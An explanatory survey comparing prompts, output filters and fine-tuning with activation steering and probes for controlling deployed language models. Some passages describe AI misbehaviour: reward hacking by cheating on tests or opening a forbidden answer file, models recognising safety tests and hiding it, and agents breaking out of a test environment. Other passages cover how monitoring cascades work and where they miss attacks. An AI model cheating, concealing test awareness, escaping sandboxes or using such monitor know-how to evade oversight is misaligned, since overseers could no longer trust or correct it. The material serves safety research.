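# Controlling deployed language models: prompts, filters and fine-tuning compared with interventions on activations

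## How a deployed language model can be controlled

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes how likely each possible next word is. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots all work this way. The organisation that runs a model for users is its operator, and the organisation that builds the model or places it on the market is its provider. Some companies are both. Operators usually want more than a plausible continuation. For example, they may want the model to keep a certain tone or refuse to help with crime.

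An operator can control a deployed language model in two broad ways. Behaviour-level control works through text or through training on examples of behaviour. Activation-level control changes the model's activations, which are numbers it computes while it runs.

### From a question to an answer

*Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which distributes open models and the software to run them, gives an example in which the operator uses the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell the model to always answer in the style of a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Before the model runs, software joins the two messages into one string, inserts markers that show where each message begins, and splits the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the operator's instruction and the user's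 question as a single sequence, with no separate channel for the operator, and continues that sequence.

Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which the model looks up in a table with one row for every entry in its vocabulary. The list passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts of a layer in a transformer, the standard design for language models. An attention block brings in information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions that it computes afresh for each token. A feed-forward block then works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its result:

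h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original list of numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token (Ferrando and colleagues also call it a representation). In the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each list holds 4,096 numbers. A request of 50 tokens therefore produces about 6.5 million numbers in the residual stream before the first word of the answer appears.

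The prediction comes from the last position, because that is the only position where attention can draw on the entire request. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the final step in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN rescales the final activation h. The matrix W turns the result into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software draws a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again for the next token. In the Hugging Face example, the tokens form a reply that opens with "Matey" and explains that helicopters are not food.

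### Where each control acts

The system prompt acts at the beginning, as tokens, and alters the activations at every layer just as any other text would. If the model gives it more weight than the user's text, it does so because of training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the higher level should take precedence in a conflict. OpenAI trains its models to follow this chain of command and acknowledges that they do not yet do so fully.

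Fine-tuning is further training, done before the request arrives, that changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that the attention and feed-forward blocks compute with. An operator who wants the model to talk like a pirate would collect questions with pirate-style answers and train the model until its own answers resemble them. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, distinguish full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, from lighter methods that freeze the original weights and train a small addition, often called an adapter. Another variant trains on people's preferences between answers instead of on example answers. In every case, the model then processes the request through its layers as before, but with different weights.

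An output filter is a separate check that blocks, replaces or flags what the model produces. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise dangerous content. It checks the answer in batches of tokens as the main model produces them, and it takes the user's question into account because some dangerous answers look harmless on their own. The filter doesn't change the main model's computation. It could block a reply in plain English or replace it with a prewritten pirate one, but the main model would go on writing plain English.

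Activation-level control acts between the prompt and the output. Software changes the activation at a chosen layer and passes it to the next layer, leaving the prompt and the stored weights unchanged. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. So an edit at layer 15 can still influence the scores that come out of layer 32.

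### Text and examples as stand-ins

System prompts, filters and fine-tuning are behaviour-level controls because of what the operator specifies: a description of the behaviour in a prompt, a test that the output must pass in a filter, and a set of examples in fine-tuning. None of these refers to whatever inside the model produces the behaviour. They stand in for it, so these methods are also called proxy-level control.

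Fine-tuning is harder to classify than prompts or filters because it changes the weights, which are internal to the model, but the operator controls that change only indirectly. The operator chooses training examples, not which weights change or what they come to do. The training algorithm then finds a change that fits the examples, usually one of many that would. OpenAI lists two consequences among the reasons its models fall short of its own specification. Training cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, which then cause it to behave wrongly in new situations. For example, a model trained on pirate answers to frivolous questions might have learned to talk like a pirate always, or only when the question is frivolous. Both rules fit the training examples, so the difference would appear only when someone asked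 a serious question, such as one about tax.

Operators intervene on activations in the hope of changing the internal cause of a behavior directly, instead of working through a proxy for it. How directly they do so depends on how they find what to change, and that step again relies on examples.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that an operator adds to activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. The usual way to get one starts from a contrast set: paired or grouped examples with and without some trait. Run the model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

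v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Suppose activations had only three numbers. Two pirate texts give (3, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), with mean (2, 1, 1). Two plain texts give (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), with mean (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the plain mean from the pirate mean gives v = (1, 0, 0). The second and third numbers vary from text to text, but they cancel because their averages are the same in both groups.

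How well unrelated features of the prompts cancel depends on the contrast set. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) paired prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They recorded activations at the letter. Because both prompts contain the same question, its contribution cancels in the subtraction. Looser groupings are also common. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gets a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation over prompts that a model answered from the mean over prompts that it refused.

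Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction for reward hacking, which in their case meant passing a programming test by cheating. They computed one direction for passages where the model chooses to hack and another for passages where it declines. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 would mean no overlap and 1 the same direction). They suspect this is because both kinds of passage mark a moment of decision near the end of the model's reasoning. They therefore subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part, some of which would have remained in a vector that contrasted hacking with everything else.

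The quality of a steering vector depends on the examples in its contrast set, just as the quality of a fine-tuned model depends on its training data. But fine-tuning makes changes throughout the model's weights, whereas a steering vector is a single list of numbers that an operator can store, compare with other vectors, scale up or down, and switch off.

Intervening on a language model's activations grew out of work on image generation, where researchers could make a face smile by shifting a model's internal numbers along a direction. Early versions for language models needed a separate classifier (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) or a new optimisation for every vector (Subramani and colleagues, 2022). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead computed the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate",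 from its activations on another, such as "Love". Panickssery and colleagues then averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise.

### Addition, projection and capping

An operator can use a direction in three ways. Let h be the activation, v the steering vector, and d the vector v scaled to length 1. The dot product h·d (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how much of h lies along d.

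Addition replaces h with

h + λv

where λ is the steering strength. A positive λ pushes towards the trait and a negative one away from it. Strengths from different papers are not comparable as they stand. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means, for example, while Meek and colleagues scale the vector to length 1 first.

Projection removes the component along d entirely:

h − (h·d)d

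Capping keeps the component within a set range. With only an upper limit τ, it is

h − max(0, h·d − τ)d

which does nothing unless the component exceeds τ, and then brings it down to exactly τ.

Take h = (2, 1, 0) and d = (1, 0, 0), so that h·d = 2. Adding −1.5d gives (0.5, 1, 0). Projection subtracts 2d and gives (0, 1, 0). Capping at 1 subtracts the excess, 1d, and gives (1, 1, 0). On this one activation the operations look like weaker and stronger versions of the same thing. A second activation, with less of the trait to begin with, shows that they are not:

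| Operation | h = (2, 1, 0) | h = (0.5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition of −1.5d | (0.5, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Projection | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Capping at 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it needs correcting, and pushes the second one past zero. Projection sends both to the same place. Capping leaves the second activation unchanged. Meek and colleagues prefer capping because an edit that changes only tokens with extreme activations disturbs less of the model's other computation.

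"Capping" can mean setting either a minimum or a maximum. The term comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked with a direction that runs from role-played characters towards a model's default assistant persona. Their cap is a minimum that raises components below τ to stop the model from drifting away from that persona. Meek and colleagues call this operation a floor and use "cap" only for a maximum, so anyone reusing a published threshold has to check which of the two it is.

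Capping also requires choosing more settings. Lu and colleagues chose the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 sample responses as the threshold τ. They found that capping one layer had too little effect to be useful, so they capped eight adjacent layers out of 64 in one model and sixteen out of 80 in another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

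In all three cases, the arithmetic is exact only at the layer and token where the operator applies it. Later layers keep adding to the residual stream and can add along d again.

Adding a constant to every activation does the same job as a bias, a constant that many networks already store among their weights. Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms", and the tutorial *Implementing activation steering* lists editing a real bias parameter as one way to steer, provided that the chosen part of the model has one. The same intervention can therefore be in the code that runs the model or in the file that holds its weights, and anyone looking for it later may need to check both. The change made by projection or capping depends on h, so no constant can reproduce it.

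### Reading and writing

Everything in the last few paragraphs writes to activations. It is also possible just to read them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and changes nothing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest type they consider learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and flags a request when

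σ(average of w·h over the tokens + b) > τ

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra cost is the probe, and this work informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe becomes part of a control only when the operator attaches an action to its flag, such as ending the conversation or running a check that uses more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe screens all traffic, and a probe combined with a separate classifier judges whatever it flags. Such a system needs access to the model's internals, as steering does, but it acts on the answer in the same way as an output filter.

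The same direction can be used both to monitor a model and to steer it. Meek and colleagues first used theirs as a monitor, tracking the component along it token by token, and noticed that it became volatile shortly before the model hacked. Partly because of such spikes, they capped the direction as well as adding to it. However, a direction that works for monitoring may not work for steering, because a probe can do well by detecting something that only accompanies a behaviour, and changing that would not change the behaviour. Mistakes in steering also change the model's answer, whereas a mistaken probe raises a false alarm but leaves the answer as it was.

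### What an operator has to weigh

Ostermann and colleagues compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering on eight criteria, among them reliability, efficiency in data and computing, and how easily an operator can undo the change. These are sensible criteria for choosing a technique. They leave out most of what matters to someone who must run a control for years or answer for it:

- Auditability is whether an outsider can check which control was running and what it did.
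- Reproducibility across versions is whether the control still has the same effect after the provider replaces the model.
- Maintenance cost is the money, computing and staff time that a control takes up once it is in service.
- Logging is whether the operator can record enough about a request to run it again later and get the same output, which is known as replay.
- Ease of explanation is whether the operator can describe the control accurately to a regulator or a customer in terms that they can follow.

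Another question is whether anyone can guarantee that a control works, either by proving from stated assumptions that it holds or by bounding its failure rate with a stated confidence. A good test score shows only how the control performed on that test.

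## Who can use each control, and what is in use in 2026

An operator's choice of model often determines which controls it can use. Prompts and output filters require access only to the model's input and output text. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a provider willing to train on the operator's examples and host the result. Activation-level control requires access to the model's computation as it runs, so the operator must either hold the weights or rent the model from a host that exposes its internals.

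### Access for three kinds of operator

Suppose a shop wants a customer-service assistant that never reveals one customer's address to another. It could buy access to a closed model through an API, which lets the shop's software send text to the provider's servers and get text back. The shop can then write a system prompt, check questions and answers with its own filter, and buy fine-tuning if the provider sells it for that model, but it doesn't receive the model's activations. The provider may well run probes on the shop's traffic, but the shop can't change their thresholds or retrain them to look for addresses.

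The shop could partly get round this by running a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) over the same conversation and training a probe on that model's activations. This might work well for addresses, because the text contains all the necessary information. It would not work for a sign that exists only in the closed model's activations, such as a pattern that precedes cheating on a task.

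A company that runs an open-weight model itself can use every control in this comparison, but it has to build more. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying and controlling the insides of models, describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* how it read activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model. Just to read them, it had to modify its own copy of SGLang, a program for serving language models. SGLang processes all the tokens of a prompt together and then produces the answer one token at a time, so the activations arrive in two different shapes. A model this large also runs on several chips at once, which makes it much harder to work with than a small model on one chip. Goodfire chose to capture activations at the points where the chips synchronise.

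A laboratory that serves its own model has the same access, plus training data and other models that nobody else has. For example, Cunningham and colleagues trained one of Anthropic's probes using every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and labelled the training examples with a classifier they had fine-tuned from the same closed model.

| Control | Customer of a closed model | Company running an open-weight model | Laboratory serving its own model |
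|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, subject to the provider's rules | Yes | Yes |
| Output filter | Yes, on text | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only what the provider sells | Yes | Yes |
| Probe | Only on a separate open model | Yes, with engineering work | Yes |
| Steering | No | Yes, with engineering work | Yes |

### Probes in front of costlier checks

Most activation-level tools that companies have disclosed using in production are probes. Their main attraction is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model computes anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

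A probe is a fairly weak classifier, though. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Companies therefore tend to use a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a check that uses more compute. Many false alarms from the probe are then acceptable, because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

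Anthropic's cascade guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a probe scores the exchange and keeps a moving average, so that one odd token does not trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system combines the two scores:

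final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score still counts toward the decision because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. On a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's scores than a second language-model classifier's scores were.

During a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that Anthropic now uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

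Two changes account for the compute saved since an earlier version of the system. That version's first stage was a small language model that processed all traffic, passed on about 10% and used about 77% of the total compute. The final system replaces this stage with a probe that uses almost no compute, leaving the other 23%, and escalates 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which cuts the remainder almost in half. On a scale where Anthropic's previous generation of filters uses 100 units of compute, the earlier version used 27.8. The two changes reduce that to about 3.5 (27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55), which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report for the final system.

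The probe let the filter run with much less compute, but the drop in refusals came from other changes. Anthropic's first published version refused 0.38% of production traffic and the version with the probe refused 0.05%, but two intermediate versions without probes had already reached 0.038% and 0.036%.

The detection rate for real attacks can't be calculated because nobody knows how many went unnoticed, so Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for a single classifier without a probe. However, these rates are based on one and two successes respectively, too few to show that either system is more robust.

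Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes read only the user's prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system lets the prompt through if the score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls in between, the system sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a judge. A Google probe can therefore clear or flag a prompt on its own, whereas Anthropic's can only clear an exchange or escalate it.

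The design of the probe matters a great deal here. The simplest kind averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes an attack buried in a long prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Their tests gave these error rates:

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
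| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed: attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

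Because attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, or 77 for every attack caught, so the doubtful cases need a second check. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges of most of their settings overlap. These are test results, and Google has not published error rates for the probes it runs in Gemini.

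OpenAI uses the same idea to watch for misbehaviour by its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as OpenAI presented it on October 29, 2026. Probes form the first layer. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another layer compares the record with network logs, then determines whether to alert a person.

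OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still assessing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in the 5%, OpenAI would estimate about 60 in all the unflagged activity. Other operators could do the same at little expense.

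OpenAI has released results only for the whole system. When it replayed the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the breakout. In a real case in September, they took 15 minutes. It is hard to attribute either result to the probes, particularly because OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

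Operators outside the large laboratories can buy probes too. Goodfire built a personal data detector for Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire staff described safety filters that work token by token while a model runs, add almost no delay and handle several languages. Because they work token by token, such filters can mark a name or an address without blocking the rest of the message.

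Goodfire's other monitor looks for reward hacking, a kind of cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. In October 2026 the monitor became available on Baseten, a company that hosts models for other businesses. Some news summaries of the launch give 94% detection with 8.7% false alarms, while others give 93% with 5.5%. At either false-alarm rate, a million honest runs would produce at least 55,000 false alarms, so a customer would want a second check on flagged runs and should measure both detection and false-alarm rates on its own traffic.

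Few dollar prices are available. Anthropic and Google both report the cost of their probes relative to other classifiers, so readers can compare designs but can't work out a budget from these figures.

### Where operators edit activations

Ember, an API from Goodfire, was the best-known hosted product for steering. It used a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to break activations down into many features, which are directions that often match a recognisable concept such as conciseness. Customers could turn these features up or down without having the model's weights. Goodfire named Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among its users.

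Customers of Goodfire's Ember could steer only with the features Goodfire chose to offer. Goodfire's *our approach to safety* says that the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and also filtered inputs and outputs. Removing those features makes sense as protection against misuse, because a customer could have turned them up, but an operator might have wanted to turn them down to make a model safer. Safety researchers had to request access to the removed features.

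Goodfire has since moved towards research tools. The product menu on its website now lists only Silico. *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes Silico as a $1,000-a-month research platform that the company first built for its own use. An operator who wants to steer a deployed model will therefore usually have to run an open-weight one.

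The most famous public demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic let anyone talk for a day to a version of Claude in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject. This showed vividly that features affect behaviour, but Anthropic offered it as a research demo, not as a way to run a product.

OpenAI has steered GPT-4o in research. Its paper *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a "misaligned persona" direction that was more active in such models, and steering away from it suppressed the bad behaviour. Further training on correct information also pushed the model back towards helpful answers. OpenAI proposed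 using the direction as an early warning during training, which again involves reading activations rather than editing them.

Laboratories have a more practical use for steering in pre-release tests. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, and may not mention that it recognised the test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text during 16 evaluations. Signs that the model recognised a test appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of them, but in most of the evaluations its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned one.

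One response is to suppress the recognition and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the model's system card, the report on testing published with it in September 2025. Researchers found directions related to recognising artificial scenarios and suppressed them during safety tests. Suppressing some of these directions made the model misbehave more often. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although an edit can also cause misbehaviour by disrupting something else.

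OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a text-based version of this experiment. According to The Decoder, covert misbehaviour rose when they removed remarks about being tested from models' written reasoning, and fell when they added such remarks. But editing the text can only remove a suspicion that the model has written down. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could recognise a test without saying so in writing, and a tester needs access to activations to remove that recognition. This is the clearest case so far of steering doing something that behaviour-level control cannot.

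Goodfire has also tried using probes during training. Booth describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with a file of answers at hand and instructions not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire instead used a probe to penalise the cheating, and says this sharply reduces it. The trained model has ordinary weights, so an operator can run it on any server without intervening on its activations. So far Goodfire has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

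A search in December 2026 found no major provider that has disclosed steering a production model. This is only weak evidence that none does, because providers publish little about how they serve their models, and a provider could store a constant steering vector in the weights as a bias, where no customer would notice it. Still, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described their probes in some detail, and Anthropic has published its use of steering in tests, so it seems more likely than not that they don't yet rely on steering to control the models they sell.

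## How well each control changes behaviour

Before 2025, published tests of steering covered only a few methods at small scale, so operators couldn't tell whether a steering vector would change behaviour more than a well-written prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same test, and prompting performed best. Newer steering methods have closed most of the gap with prompting, largely by learning from what prompts do inside the model. These comparisons exclude output filters because filters don't change how the model writes.

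### Prompting against steering on AxBench

The task in AxBench is to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe, a good answer is a usable recipe that mentions the bridge.

Wu and colleagues tested two of Google's open Gemma-2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For each concept, they collected 72 answers that contained it and 72 that did not. They computed most of their steering vectors from both groups, but fine-tuned only on the answers that contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from a description of the concept. The models then answered ten requests per concept under each method. For steering, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best one for each concept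 using five of the requests, and scored it on the other five.

Another language model judged every answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer that is fluent and full of bridges but ignores the request gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. An answer with 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest gets 1.5. At layer 20, which they tested in both models, the mean scores were:

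| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained edit | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Weights, through a small addition | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | Activations, along one direction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
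| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting works best and fine-tuning second best. Fine-tuning's place in that ranking depends on counting LoReFT as fine-tuning. LoReFT learns from examples, as fine-tuning does, but it edits the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, so it is arguably an activation-level control. The results show that a direction computed by averaging is much weaker than a prompt, but that an edit trained to produce the right text can work nearly as well as a prompt, at least in the smaller model. They therefore don't show that activations are a bad place to intervene.

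Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer the model well. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.942 at detecting whether a text contained a concept (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), slightly better than a prompted language model at 0.929. Linear probes scored 0.940 at detection, but when Wu and colleagues used the same directions for steering, the average score was 0.098 out of 2.

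AxBench is a limited guide for operators. Even prompting got only about half of the available points on the larger model. The concepts come from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many are oddly narrow. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, chose not to use the list for this reason, citing "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. An operator is more likely to want a polite tone or a refusal.

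The poor result for sparse autoencoders is also partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with supervision and got close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

### Steering methods that learn from prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes activations. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large on some tokens, especially at sentence boundaries and where the answer could have taken a different direction, and close to zero on others. An ordinary steering vector changes the activations by the same amount on every token.

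Their method computes the strength for each token from its activation h:

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and training finds z, w and b. The most successful version is trained to match the activations that the prompt produced. For the persona tests, the training data included only answers where the prompt had worked.

Applied at every layer, this version scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the 2B model, some of the gain came with a loss of relevance to the user's request. At a single layer of the 9B model, the token-specific version scored 0.900, a constant vector trained on the same target scored 0.903, and difference of means scored 0.322. The improvement at that layer therefore came from the training rather than from varying the strength by token.

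Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 out of 100 on the three models. Their best method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9, while difference of means, the standard way of making a steering vector, scored only 28.9, 30.2 and 34.8. Prompting is therefore a strong baseline for personas as well.

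*DIAL* (2026) starts from the model's predictions instead of its activations. The method compares the probability of each next token with and without an instruction, and combines them as

p(token) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) · p(with)^α

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose a word has probability 0.1 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. Before rescaling, α = 0.5 weakens the instruction's effect and gives 0.14, while α = 2 strengthens it and gives 0.4. Computing these probabilities directly takes two runs of the model per token, so the researchers trained a small adapter that edits activations at one layer to get a similar result in one run.

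On AxBench with the 9B model, the adapter scored 1.059 at α = 2 and prompting scored 1.049. On concepts held out from the benchmark's main list, prompting scored slightly higher, 1.060 to 1.036. The adapter's main advantage is graded control. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased the concept score from 0.20 to 1.42, whereas telling the model in the prompt how strongly to follow an instruction did not give fine control.

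Both methods depend on prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte's method copies prompts that worked, and the adapter in *DIAL* takes the instruction's text as input and learns from the instruction's effect. If an instruction has little effect on a model, neither method has much to learn from. They are better seen as ways to turn a prompt into an adjustable control on activations than as ways to find a cause of behaviour that prompts can't reach.

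Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a mathematical reason why the two kinds of control can be so similar. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors v, one per token, with weights proportional to a. Adding a prompt token p to the request adds a·v for that token to the sum. Editing the last existing token n has the same effect if its new weight and vector are

a′ = aₙ + aₚ and v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

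They prove that such an edit exists if some direction changes the token's weight without changing its vector. The proof covers only attention at one layer with the other activations held fixed, so it does not show that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

Researchers have tried steering a model only briefly, at the end of the prompt, then stopping. Across four models and five tasks, steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to general ability. In one example, editing the activations at the final prompt token made the model open with "Sorry" and continue refusing.

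In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a maths problem. Steering was stronger on refusing harmful requests and giving the maths answer in plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency, while an instruction to use a box follows it. This plausibly explains when steering is worth the extra effort, although the evidence comes mainly from one pair of tasks.

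### Exact instructions and combined controls

Prompting keeps a clear lead when an instruction is exact, such as "respond in JSON". IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The table compares prompting with the best steering result on Gemma-2 9B, and with the best combination of the two:

| Test | Prompting | Steering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, main concept list (DIAL) | 1.049 | 1.059 | 1.198 |
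| IFEval, format instructions (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 85.7% | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| IFEval, full set (DIAL) | 72.8% | 53.8% | 77.4% |

The results in the last two columns look somewhat better than they are because the best setting was picked after the fact. The two IFEval rows use different subsets and scoring, so they can't be compared with each other, but both show the same pattern. A single direction can make text more Shakespearean, but it is a poor way to convey an instruction like "exactly three sections", and Heyman and Vandeputte found several instruction types that their method barely learned to imitate.

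Combining the two doesn't always help. In *DIAL*, adding the adapter at α = 1 improved on prompting alone in five of six models, but the sixth model's score fell from 72.3% to 71.9%. With Heyman and Vandeputte's combinations, models followed more instructions, but some combinations produced less coherent text.

### Larger models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, developed a different way to find directions, and *Science* published the final version of the work in February 2026. For each layer they train a nonlinear classifier f to recognise a concept from activations, and then compute

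M = average over examples of ∇f ∇fᵀ

where ∇f lists how much the classifier's prediction changes as each number in the activation changes. The main eigenvector of M is the direction that affects the prediction most, and they add that direction to the activations at its layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts are enough for a concept. The method can steer towards Shakespearean English, particular programming languages or several concepts at once, including some concepts that earlier contrastive methods failed on.

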